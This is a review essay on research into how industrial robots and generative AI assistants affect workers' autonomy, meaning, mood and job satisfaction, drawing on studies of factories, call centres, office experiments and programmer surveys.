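Some of the robot study's findings changed between versions. Nikolova and colleagues released the first version in 2022, covering 13 industries and using only the 2010 and 2015 surveys. It reported that robots harmed every measured aspect of work except competence, and that social tasks and computer use helped workers keep their autonomy. The later versions also reported a loss of competence. Adding the 2021 survey can't explain this change, because that survey left out the competence questions, so the cause is probably the added industry or another change to the analysis.

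The claim about social tasks weakened across the three versions of the paper. In the December 2023 version, the effect was only marginally significant, though the researchers still mentioned it in the abstract, and they dropped the claim from the published 2024 paper. The protective effect of computer use appears in all three versions. The 2023 version also reported that medium-skilled workers lost less autonomy, while the published one attributes nearly identical figures to high-skilled workers, so the researchers had probably swapped the labels.

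The 2021 survey differs most from the earlier ones on autonomy. In the December 2023 version of the paper, autonomy falls by 0.9 points per unit on the robot scale in 2010 and 1.0 in 2015, but only 0.1 in 2021. The researchers describe the 2021 effect as positive, although their figures put it close to zero. They suggest that workers may have adapted to the robots and learned to benefit from them.

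They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the change may come from a different mix of respondents. Because of the pandemic, interviewers phoned people in 2021 instead of visiting them, and 54 percent of respondents had higher education, up from about 30 percent in the earlier surveys. Highly educated workers tend to have more autonomy and lost less of it to robots.

The research project UNTANGLED (2024) analysed the same 2021 survey and linked advanced digital technologies to better safety, fairer pay and more autonomy, particularly among younger and older workers. These technologies include more than robots, and the unusual sample may have affected this result too. Still, it is another sign that the loss of autonomy seen in 2010 and 2015 does not occur in every period or with every type of machine.

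### Injuries and mental health

Robots can make a job safer even if they make it less interesting. Nikolova and colleagues summarise research by Gihleb and co-authors (2022), which found that workplace injuries fell in US cities with more robots, and that workers exposed to robots in Germany had less physical strain and less disability. Lifting and welding are hard on the body, so a worker may reasonably accept some loss of variety in exchange for less pain.

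In the same US cities, however, more robots were associated with worse mental health and more deaths from alcohol and drugs. These figures cover everyone in a city, including people who lost their jobs, so they don't show that working next to robots is distressing. In Germany, Gihleb and co-authors used a survey of individuals and found no effect on mental health or satisfaction with work.

Abeliansky and Beulmann (2021) used the same German survey and did find worse mental health in industries that were adding robots, particularly among men and workers with routine tasks. They attributed the harm mainly to job insecurity. Their design is stronger in one respect than that of the European study on meaning, because they followed the same people over time and so could control for lasting differences between individuals. The conflicting results from the German survey suggest that findings depend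 heavily on the method used.

Antón and co-authors found that robots made work more intense in European regions between 1995 and 2005 but had no effect on workers' discretion over how to do their jobs.

### Fear of replacement

A robot in a nearby factory can also affect workers whose tasks stay the same, if they expect a machine to take over those tasks later. Schwabe and Castellacci (2020) studied this in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, using surveys of several thousand workers in Norway from 2016 to 2019. About 40 percent feared that a smart machine might replace them. The researchers found that this fear reduced job satisfaction, mainly among low-skilled workers, whose routine tasks are easier to automate.

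Schwabe and Castellacci also used an instrumental variable, but for a different purpose. Unhappy workers may worry more about everything, including machines, so the researchers needed a source of fear that did not depend on a worker's mood. They used how quickly companies in the worker's region and industry had introduced robots.

The Norwegian method works only if robots affect satisfaction through fear alone. If robots also make jobs more monotonous or reduce autonomy, as Nikolova and colleagues argue, it would count that harm as an effect of fear. The evidence that robots change the work itself is therefore a reason to doubt the size of the Norwegian estimate, though fear plausibly accounts for some of the dissatisfaction.

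Nikolova and colleagues checked whether job insecurity could explain their results. Workers who thought they might lose their job within six months scored 2.6 points lower on meaning, nearly three times the loss projected for the food industry. But robots did not reduce meaning any more for these workers than for the rest, so the researchers concluded that fear of job loss was unlikely to explain their findings. Six months is a short time, however, and a welder who feels safe for that long may still doubt that her trade will last another ten years.

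### New estimates from 2025 and 2026

*Industrial robots and workers' well-being in Europe* (Bogusz and Bellani, 2025) used European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2018 and an instrumental variable to estimate how robots affect workers' life satisfaction, happiness, health and influence at work. Robots reduced the well-being of workers with a medium level of education, especially their sense of purpose and autonomy, but improved the well-being of workers with low or high education.

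The negative effects were stronger for women than for men. Life satisfaction fell most in the UK and Eastern Europe, where, according to the researchers, weaker social policies and unions may leave workers less protected.

Bogusz and Bellani found that the least educated gained, while Nikolova and colleagues found that less educated workers lost the most autonomy. The results may differ because the studies group workers differently. Nikolova and colleagues compared university-level workers with everyone else, and 57 percent of their sample had secondary education while only 4 percent had no more than primary. So Bogusz and Bellani might class most of these "less educated" workers as medium-educated. Both studies may be describing skilled manual workers, such as machinists, whose trade robots can partly take over.

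The studies disagree more clearly about highly educated workers. Bogusz and Bellani found that these workers gained well-being, while Nikolova and colleagues found that they lost at least as much meaning in their work as others did. Well-being and meaning are different outcomes, since someone can be happier with life overall while finding their job less worthwhile.

Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis of meaning with the next European Working Conditions Survey, from 2024. Interviewers again spoke to workers face to face, reaching 36,644 in 35 countries, according to *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* by Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey. Researchers could therefore use the data to check whether the loss of autonomy really disappeared or only seemed to because the 2021 interviews were done by phone.

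### What industry averages hide

Eurofound also reports that only 3 percent of workers in the EU use hardware such as collaborative robots, which work alongside people. The surveys from 2010 to 2021 did not record whether respondents worked with robots. Nikolova and colleagues know how many robots the Spanish car industry has, but not whether a particular worker there works beside a robot, repairs robots or works in sales.

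A small average loss could therefore mean a large loss for a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robots change the work of 10 out of 100 employees in an industry. If those 10 each lose 10 points of meaning, or a full standard deviation, and the other 90 lose nothing, the average falls by 1 point. That is close to the loss projected for the food industry, but losing 10 points would seriously harm the people affected. The average would also fall by 1 point if all 100 employees lost 1 point each, which few of them would notice.

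Averages can also change without any change in individual workers' experience. If a robot replaces the people with the dullest jobs, the average rises because they are no longer counted, an effect known as survivor bias. If the company then hires people to load the robot and they find this tedious, the average falls again, even though everyone else's work is the same. Since each survey reached different workers, the researchers could not separate such changes in the workforce from changes in how individuals felt.

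Nikolova and colleagues found that robots had about the same effect on newcomers as on people who had been with their company longer. This is some evidence against the idea that workers get used to robots, but the comparison doesn't include workers who left. Research from Germany suggests that robots displaced manufacturing workers while services created new jobs. Nikolova and colleagues' data leave out most service industries, so a welder who lost her task to a robot and now works at a supermarket would not be in their sample.

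## AI assistance in customer support and office work

Employers know exactly which call-centre and office workers had access to AI software and when, and some have let researchers assign access at random. This makes the software's effects on workers easier to study than those of industrial robots, because researchers can rarely identify which workers deal with the robots. But many of the AI experiments lasted a day or less, and all the main ones used AI that is now at least two years old.

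### An AI that suggests what to type

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large software company. Most agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

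The company introduced an AI assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released about two years before ChatGPT and that was far weaker than today's models. During each chat, the assistant displayed suggested replies and links to technical documents, which only the agent could see. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

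The firm that supplied the assistant had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. This is much like the transfer of skilled workers' knowledge that Braverman described, except that the agents' tasks were not simplified. They still handled whole conversations, with the assistant's help.

Agents received the assistant after a three-hour training session. Only two people gave the training, so members of the same team started in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had just received the assistant with agents who did not have it, using difference-in-differences as the Korean self-checkout study did. Managers tended to pick agents who already resolved more problems per hour to go first, but the method removes lasting differences of this kind.

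### Who got better at the job

With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth showed a small decline in quality and no clear change in speed. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

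The beginners seem to have learned from the assistant, not just copied its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at periods when the software failed, so agents had no suggestions to copy. Agents still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had the assistant. The gain was larger for agents who had used it for longer, and it appeared among those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

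Failures were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems at those times. Still, this is evidence that the assistant taught beginners something lasting rather than deskilling them.

The best agents may have had the opposite experience. They followed more of the suggestions over time, with their use rising at the same rate as everyone else's, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. The researchers think these agents may have accepted adequate replies because doing so took less effort than writing better ones. If so, they were using their skill less even though their job still called for it.

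### Politer customers and fewer resignations

Support agents often deal with swearing, abuse and messages typed in capital letters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used another language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1. After an agent got the assistant, the average score rose by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation. The tone of the agents' own messages hardly changed, since it was already friendly. In the Shift Project's survey, by contrast, self-checkout was associated with slightly more disrespect from customers.

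The share of chats in which customers asked to speak to a manager also fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 percent to about 4.5 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that customers had more confidence in the agent.

Requests for a manager fell less per shift than per chat because agents also handled more chats with the assistant. At the original rate of 2.4 chats an hour, an agent would handle about 19 chats in an eight-hour shift and get an average of 1.15 requests for a manager. With the assistant, she would handle about 22 chats and get 1.0 requests. This is a drop of about 13 percent per shift, roughly half the drop per chat.

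Agents' output rose partly because they handled several chats at once. Supermarket attendants found it stressful to serve several customers at the same time, and agents may have felt the same, but the study did not measure stress or job satisfaction. The researchers instead used departures, including resignations, as a broad sign of how workers responded.

Among agents with less than six months' experience, about 25 percent of those without the assistant left, and the rate was around 10 percentage points lower for those with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about this result than their others. An agent can leave only once, so they could not compare the same person before and after getting the assistant. Managers may also have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

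Higher pay could also explain the lower turnover. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's income, and the company tied them to targets such as chats per hour. Agents who worked faster probably earned more, at least until the company raised the targets, which managers said was common. Beginners might therefore have stayed because customers were kinder, because they felt more capable or because they earned more, and only the first two reasons would mean that the work itself had become more fulfilling.

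### What agents reported about their mood

Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), studied agents at an American company that delivers prepared meals and answers customers by chat, email and phone. In 2021 the company gave its chat agents an AI tool that suggested replies, much like the one at the software company. The researchers randomised when each agent received the tool. At the end of every working day, agents rated their mood on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

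The AI tool made agents who worked only by chat happier, but agents who also answered phone calls or emails became less happy overall. Their mood dropped on the days when they worked without the tool. On chat days, they seem to have benefited about as much as the chat-only agents. Averaged across both groups, mood was lower among agents who had the tool.

Zhang and Narayandas argue that once agents had experienced the easier version of the job, the ordinary version felt worse by comparison than it had before. Interviews with the agents supported this explanation. However, the paper classifies phone and email days inconsistently. In one passage, the researchers count them as days without AI even for agents who already had the tool, but a test for disappointment would need to count those agents' phone and email days separately.

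New agents gained the most. According to the researchers, an average agent without the tool needed more than a year of experience to feel as happy as a new agent who had the tool.

The tool also made both negative and very happy moods rarer. The estimates imply that it doubled the odds of an agent reporting a neutral or better mood rather than a negative one. But among agents who were at least somewhat happy, it cut the odds of being "very happy" by about 60 percent. For example, if 30 out of 100 such ratings had been "very happy" before, about 14 would be afterwards.

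Agents said in interviews that solving a customer's problem was psychologically rewarding. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that a day of clicking on suggested replies is less stressful but also less satisfying, since the agent may wonder whether she or the AI helped the customer. She would then lose some of what Martela and Riekki call beneficence, which made work meaningful for their respondents. Zhang and Narayandas also say that agents may have felt threatened by the tool. Disappointment on phone and email days could also explain some of the missing "very happy" ratings, because this analysis does not appear to separate agents who worked only by chat from the rest.

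### Writing tasks and a day at Procter & Gamble

The first well-known experiment on office work with ChatGPT dates from early 2023, within months of the chatbot's release. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave half the participants access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40 percent less time and produced better work.

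A summary of an earlier version of *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which had 444 participants, reports that people who used ChatGPT were more satisfied and more confident in their abilities. They were also both more worried and more excited about automation. ChatGPT did much of the rough drafting, so people spent more of their effort on ideas and editing, as optimists about automation hope. But the participants were doing paid assignments online, without colleagues and with no career or reputation at stake, and their answers describe how a new tool felt on a single occasion.

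*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and co-authors, tested AI on tasks closer to ordinary office work, in an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The 791 professionals who took part each spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units, and the best ideas went to senior managers. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

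People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Before and after the task, participants rated how enthusiastic, energetic and excited they felt, and how anxious, frustrated and distressed. The table shows the change in these feelings, in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Way of working | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
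|---|---|---|
| In a pair, no AI | +0.27 | no clear change |
| Alone, with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| In a pair, with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.46 means the average person working alone with AI had a bigger improvement in mood than about two-thirds of those working alone without it. The reduction in negative feelings was smaller, and for pairs it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for seniority, experience, gender and previous use of AI.

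Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can provide some of the emotional benefits of a human teammate. Their questions support a narrower conclusion, because none of the six feelings they asked about measures relatedness. A person can feel energetic after a day of working with a chatbot and still have missed her colleagues.

The participants' expectations may also have affected the results. They had signed up for a company programme to learn about generative AI, and those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed, even though the researchers did not tell them that other groups existed. Also, most pairs had never met before and talked only by video, so the results are a poor guide to how people feel about long-standing colleagues.

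Participants with AI produced better work but were less confident about it. They were 9 percentage points less likely than those working alone without AI to expect their idea to rank in the top tenth. Many kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences. Participants with AI also chose the best of their five initial ideas about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI. The researchers suggest that people may absorb an idea less deeply when AI helps to develop it.

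The Procter & Gamble staff were a little like Clémence, the BigGrocery cashier who became faster and more accurate but felt that she was working poorly, in that better results did not make them feel more competent. Clémence was comparing herself with a machine, while the Procter & Gamble staff may have doubted how good the ideas were or how much of them was their own. Noy and Zhang's participants did gain confidence in their abilities, perhaps because they were judging themselves in general, whereas the Procter & Gamble staff were predicting how one idea would rank against others.

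### Working alone after using AI

People who use AI at work still do many tasks without it. Suqing Wu and co-authors ran four experiments with about 3,500 participants to study how those tasks feel (Scientific Reports, 2025). Participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second one alone, while others did both alone.

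Braun (2025) reports in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent and boredom rose by 20 percent among people who moved from working with AI to working alone. Like the percentages in the robot study, these depend on how the researchers numbered the scale, so they are a poor guide to how much anyone would notice the change.

The researchers write in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* that they also measured how much control people felt they had. They think participants lost their connection to a task when they no longer felt fully in charge of the result. For example, a manager who has ChatGPT write a performance review loses the part of the task that requires thought and personal knowledge, which is working out what her employee did well.

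That explains why the AI-assisted task might be less absorbing, but motivation dropped during the next task, when people were back in control of the work. The contrast between the tasks may explain this better. Writing an email from scratch can feel slow to someone who has just watched ChatGPT produce a page of text in seconds. The meal company's agents had a similar experience when they switched from AI-assisted chat to the phone.

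Wu and colleagues recommend that companies alternate between AI-assisted and independent tasks. The evidence from the meal company gives some reason to doubt this, because the agents whose mood suffered were the ones who switched between working with and without AI. The researchers also suggest that the AI draft only an outline, which the manager then fills in. This avoids the switching problem and lets her do the thinking while still getting help.

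### Why these results can all be true

The experiments seem to conflict about whether AI makes office work more enjoyable, in large part because researchers asked at different times and about different feelings.

| Study | When people answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | after writing tasks | more satisfied with ChatGPT |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | before and after a one-day task | more excited and less anxious with AI |
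| Wu and colleagues | after a later task without AI | less motivated and more bored if they had used AI before |
| Zhang and Narayandas | every working day for months | happier on days with AI, unhappier on other days, and less often "very happy" |

AI can make a task more pleasant and make the next one, without AI, feel worse by comparison. Suppose an employee rates how pleasant her tasks are at 5 out of 7 before she starts using AI. Afterwards, she rates the tasks she does with AI at 5.5 and those she still does alone at 4.5. A researcher who asks about only one kind of task will find only the gain or only the loss. Her average rating stays at 5 if she spends half her time on AI-assisted tasks, rises if she spends more, and falls if she spends less.

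If contrast is the only cause, the boredom should fade once people get used to the difference, or disappear if they use AI for everything. Lost ownership would be harder to fix, because someone who feels that the AI did the work would find even the AI-assisted tasks less rewarding, and using AI for more tasks would make this worse. The short experiments can't separate the two explanations because none followed people long enough. The meal company's data suggest that both may contribute, since agents were disappointed on days without the tool and, although the tool made them less unhappy, they were seldom very happy.

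Excitement, satisfaction and intrinsic motivation also differ from one another. Excitement is partly a response to novelty, and most of the Procter & Gamble participants had little experience with this kind of AI. Satisfaction can rise without intrinsic motivation, since a person may enjoy finishing a dull report in ten minutes without becoming more interested in reports. None of the four studies measured meaningful work with questions like Martela and Riekki's, so they do not show whether AI makes office work more or less meaningful.

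How people divide the work with AI also matters. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) compares several ways of sharing writing tasks with AI. Many of them saved time, but writers who had only a passive part in the early, creative stage could be less satisfied and produce worse work. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people spent more of their effort on ideas when ChatGPT did the drafting. Writers may mind giving up the ideas more than the drafting, which would explain both results.

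### Surveys of AI and wellbeing

Experiments study people who have just been given a particular tool, but surveys can show whether workers in general feel better or worse as AI spreads. In the best-known example, Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used a German survey that follows the same people year after year. Their data run from 2000 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so "AI" here mostly means earlier systems, such as software that recognises images or makes predictions.

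In 2023 the labour research institute IZA summarised a working paper in which workers exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives, with no sign of harm to their mental health. But the version published in 2025 reports no significant harm to wellbeing when the researchers measure exposure by occupation. They find small negative effects on job and life satisfaction when they use workers' own reports of how much they deal with AI.

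An occupation-based measure of AI exposure gives everyone in a job the same score, based on how well AI can do that job's typical tasks. A bookkeeper whose employer has never bought AI gets the same score as one who uses it all day. Like the industry averages for robots, this can hide an effect on the people who use the technology.

Workers' own reports identify AI users better than the occupational measure does, but they may miss people who don't realise that a search tool or spam filter contains AI. People who are already unhappy at work may also be quicker to notice a system they resent, which would link AI to dissatisfaction even if AI had no effect. The occupational measure probably understates harm to users, and the self-reported one may overstate it. Both results are compatible with users of early AI losing a little satisfaction or none.

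More recent European evidence points in a similar direction but is no more conclusive. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026), based on more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, reports a weak link between exposure to AI at work and lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its measure of exposure combines AI systems with task-allocation software and automated tracking of workers, so it would count both an employee who is tracked and one who uses a chatbot to improve her emails. The Shift Project found that older service workers were less satisfied where employers tracked their speed, so tracking alone might explain the weak average link.

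By contrast, *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (2026) links working with AI to greater engagement at work. It attributes part of the link to people finding their work more meaningful and having more confidence in their creativity. This is one of the few studies of AI in the office to consider meaning separately from satisfaction. But the engagement may have come before the AI, since engaged employees may be the first to try a new tool and the most likely to find good uses for it.

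The European study and this one also look at different uses of AI. Employees who describe themselves as collaborating with AI probably have some choice over how they use it, so their autonomy, in the terms of the job characteristics model, could stay the same or rise. Software that allocates tasks takes choices away, which would lower autonomy. Researchers can't distinguish these situations with a survey that asks only whether people are exposed to AI at work.

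### Experts and the study that MIT disowned

The newest agents at both the software company and the meal company gained the most, whether in output or mood. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer service field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the way top-performing agents work. In the research on sharing writing tasks with AI, the writers who started out best seemed to suffer most when they had no part in the creative stage.

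For several months, a widely discussed paper seemed to show that AI makes experts less satisfied with their jobs. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a graduate student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. The paper described a company with more than 1,000 materials scientists, some of whom had received an AI tool that helped them discover new materials. It reported that discoveries and patents increased greatly, but that most of the scientists became less satisfied with their work.

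The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the study, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. Two leading MIT economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, praised it, and Acemoglu called it "fantastic". Its appeal was that it seemed to follow highly skilled people in a real workplace for a long time and to measure both their output and their satisfaction, which hardly any other study had done.

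After people raised concerns about the research, MIT carried out a confidential review. On May 16, 2025, it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the website where it had appeared, and had contacted The Quarterly Journal of Economics, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. The Decoder quotes MIT's disciplinary committee as having "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* later reported that he appeared to have invented the entire study.

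The paper's figures, including those on satisfaction, are therefore not usable even as weak evidence to combine with other weak evidence, because they may not come from real scientists. Articles and reviews written before May 2025 may contain the claim that AI makes scientists less happy, and some give no other source for it.

The claim could still be true, but the reliable studies of skilled support agents mostly measured how fast and how well they worked. The meal company's mood ratings showed that experienced agents gained less than new ones, but did not show that they lost. Nobody has yet published a reliable study like the one Toner-Rodgers described, in which experts use AI for months and report their satisfaction throughout.

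## What programmers report about satisfaction and meaning

Surveys of programmers come closest to that missing study of experts who use AI for months. Many programmers use AI every day, and researchers have asked them about their workload, concentration and interest in the job. But none of the main surveys asked the same people about job satisfaction or meaning both before and after they started using AI. Most programmers find that AI makes the work less tedious, and some find the workload easier. There is little evidence on whether the work has become more or less fulfilling, and the answers are divided.

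### What programmers do all week and what they like doing

Programmers spend most of the week on things other than writing code. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 programmers at Microsoft in India and the United States in the summer of 2024. A typical respondent spent about 11 percent of the week coding, 12 percent on meetings and other communication, and 9 percent debugging (finding and fixing errors). Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2026), in *The AI-Native Developer*, an article in the magazine ACM Queue, put coding at 14 percent. Both articles appear to use the same survey, so one figure is probably a median and the other an average.

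Other surveys give higher figures. Atlassian (2025), which sells software to programming teams, reports 16 percent. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) reports an average estimate of 29 percent from 21 programmers at the German software company SAP. The surveys divide the week differently, which may explain part of the gap. Microsoft was also pushing to improve security in the summer of 2024, which may have left less time for coding.

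The Microsoft programmers wanted to code more. In their ideal week, they would spend about 20 percent of their time coding, and 15 percent designing new systems instead of 6. Those whose actual week was closer to their ideal were more satisfied with their week. Across 16 activities, the actual and ideal shares of time differed by an average of 4.7 percentage points among very satisfied programmers and 10.4 points among very dissatisfied ones. If the 16 activities make up the whole week, a very satisfied programmer would have to move about 38 percent of her time to other activities to reach her ideal, and a very dissatisfied one about 83 percent. Dissatisfaction may also cause some of this gap, since a bad week can make any task seem like a waste of time.

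A programmer's ideal week may include work they don't enjoy. The same programmers wanted more time for documentation, the written explanations of how software works, perhaps because they suffer when it is missing. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) cites a survey in which programmers rated documentation and writing tests as their least enjoyable tasks and the ones they were most likely to hand to AI. Building new features was the task they enjoyed most and were least likely to hand over.

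Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, looked at such preferences in more detail. In July 2025 they asked 860 Microsoft programmers to rate tasks by how much each one matters, how well it fits their interests and identity, how accountable they are for the result, and how much mental effort it takes. Respondents already used AI heavily for coding and testing and wanted it to improve. They also wanted more relief from chores such as documentation, but set clear limits on using AI for mentoring and other work that depends on relationships.

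In *The AI-native developer*, a newsletter summary of the ACM Queue article he co-wrote, Brian Houck reports that coding, debugging, system design and testing scored high on all four ratings, including identity. Programmers therefore want AI's help with the tasks they identify with most, but they can accept that help without giving up control. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where programmers limit AI's freedom to act, found that people who see a task as central to their identity keep the decisions about it for themselves. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) similarly summarizes the earlier research as showing that programmers look to AI to refine their craft in core work and to reduce toil elsewhere.

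Coding assistants write tests and boilerplate, the standard code that programmers repeat with small changes, but they also write new features, the work programmers enjoy most. Programming therefore only partly fits the prediction that machines will take the dull tasks and leave the interesting ones.

If coding takes up 14 percent of a 40-hour week, or about five and a half hours, an AI assistant that halves this saves a programmer almost three hours. If she spends them designing systems, she moves closer to the ideal week that the Microsoft programmers described. If she spends them in meetings and checking code that colleagues produced with AI, she has only replaced half of her favourite task with work she didn't want. Atlassian reports that programmers use the time they save to improve code, build features and write documentation, though it has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

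### Less drudgery and more manageable workloads

Programmers agree most that AI relieves them of repetitive work. Before their study began, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues asked 22 SAP programmers in California to rate statements about AI at work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All of them agreed that AI helps with monotonous tasks (average 4.5). They also tended to agree that it makes them more productive (4.3) and their work less strenuous (4.1). Sixteen were satisfied or very satisfied with using AI tools, and none were dissatisfied.

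The study then followed them for four days, with exercises in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on the first and last days. Afterwards one participant said it had made them realise "how much I enjoy no longer writing my own comments and unit tests". Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also cite a survey by Ngwenyama and co-authors in which Copilot contributed to greater satisfaction, less frustration and a sense of flourishing at work.

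A larger survey links AI use to more manageable workloads. In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners from 56 open-source communities, whose members develop software that anyone can use and modify. They compared people who used AI often or always with those who used it sometimes, rarely or never.

| Statement | Frequent AI users | Other respondents |
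|---|---|---|
| My workload is manageable | 68.6% | 55.3% |
| I feel secure in my job | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| I feel exhausted from work | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| I am becoming less interested in work | 46.0% | 59.6% |

Frequent users were 13 points more likely to find their workload manageable and almost 14 points less likely to be losing interest in their work. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance unless one of the groups was very small. The differences in job security and exhaustion are small enough that chance could explain them.

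The high levels of exhaustion and lost interest in the last two rows may partly reflect neutral answers, because Afroz and colleagues elsewhere group "no change" with unfavourable answers. Frequent users still do better in the comparison, but "almost half are losing interest" could be too gloomy a reading.

The survey also can't show that AI caused the differences. Programmers who still enjoy their work may be more willing to try new tools, and those with too much to do may have no time to learn them. Employers who provide good AI tools may also plan workloads better.

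Respondents' comments suggest why a manageable workload can still be tiring. Somebody has to check what the AI writes, and 84 percent of frequent users said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. One respondent finished features faster but with a "significantly higher human brain compute load". Others said managers expected more work simply because the tools existed.

The SAP programmers' diaries show a similar drawback. They recorded and rated 445 tasks on three ordinary working days. For tasks such as coding, debugging and testing, they reported more mental effort with AI than without it (4.7 compared with 4.1) and no clear difference in productivity. Before the study, they had tended to agree that AI reduces mental effort.

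The programmers may have saved AI for their harder tasks, which would explain the extra effort. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think this less likely, because the participants mostly described using it for routine work. Another possibility is that relief from typing is easy to notice and remember, while the effort of checking is spread over the day.

Vella and Blincoe's respondents also described how AI helped them start on programming languages, tools and problems that had previously seemed out of reach, and one felt "more confident picking up new tools". In self-determination theory, this is a gain in perceived competence. But another respondent warned that you can get a working solution without understanding why it works.

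### More output and less concentration

Of these researchers, only Vella and Blincoe followed the same programmers for as long as six months, questioning them in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They recruited through their professional networks, online communities and nine companies that agreed to pass on the invitation. Of the 158 eligible people who answered the first questionnaire, 95 also completed the second. Participants came from many countries, but about half of those who completed the second questionnaire were from New Zealand. At the start, most used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or both.

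By the second round, 82 percent said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and only 2 percent said they spent more. Reviewing was the only task on which the average respondent reported spending more time than before, and the increase was slight. Among people who answered both rounds, the balance shifted over the six months from creating things, such as designs and code, towards checking them.

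In both rounds, 84 percent said AI had made them more productive. The participants also rated AI's effect on three aspects of their work, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The table shows the averages for the 94 people with complete answers in both rounds.

| Effect of AI on | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and usefulness of feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 |
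| Flow, or uninterrupted concentration | 3.54 | 3.36 |

Vella and Blincoe describe this as a paradox: productivity stays high while the experience of the work worsens. The figures support a milder version. All three averages were still above 3 in April, so the typical participant still thought that AI improved her concentration, though by less than she had thought six months earlier. The gain in feedback was statistically significant, but the declines in the other two could be due to chance.

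A minority had a worse experience, which the averages don't show. The share who said that AI had harmed at least one of the three aspects rose from 14 to 27 percent, or from about 13 people to 25. Most of the increase came from people who said AI had made their concentration worse. Based on Vella and Blincoe's percentages, there were about seven of them in October and about 19 in April. One of these people described having less time "in the zone" because they now switched tasks while the AI produced code.

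By the second round, programmers' absorption in their work was also less closely related to how productive they felt. The correlation between the two ratings fell from 0.49 in October to 0.20 in April, so their shared variation fell from about 24 percent to about 4 percent. A programmer could feel very productive on a day when she had hardly concentrated on anything for long. That matters for fulfilment because people seek out absorbing work for its own sake, but they may value high output mainly because their employer does.

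Vella and Blincoe acknowledge that their study leaves the question of satisfaction open, and they suggest that future research test whether programmers find it satisfying to direct, evaluate and correct AI. Survivor bias may also make their results too favourable. They questioned only people who currently used AI, so the second round would not include someone who gave it up because it ruined her concentration.

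### Whether the work feels less meaningful

In their ACM Queue article, Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues make the broadest claim about meaning, that many programmers find their work less meaningful than it used to be. They draw on the Microsoft surveys of 484 and 860 programmers and on interviews with 22 people fluent in using AI.

The surveys give this claim little direct support. In the first, programmers reported how satisfied they were with the past week, and in the second, how they saw individual tasks at a single point in time. Neither questionnaire's published description mentions a question about whether the work had become less meaningful, so the claim may rest on the interviews or on other research.

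The article also claims, more narrowly, that programmers now use AI more but spend less time on work they find meaningful. *AI Where It Matters* cites similar industry evidence that programmers who used AI spent less time on work they considered valuable but reported greater satisfaction and frequent flow. A programmer may spend fewer hours on valuable work and still enjoy the week more if the remaining work has become less tedious.

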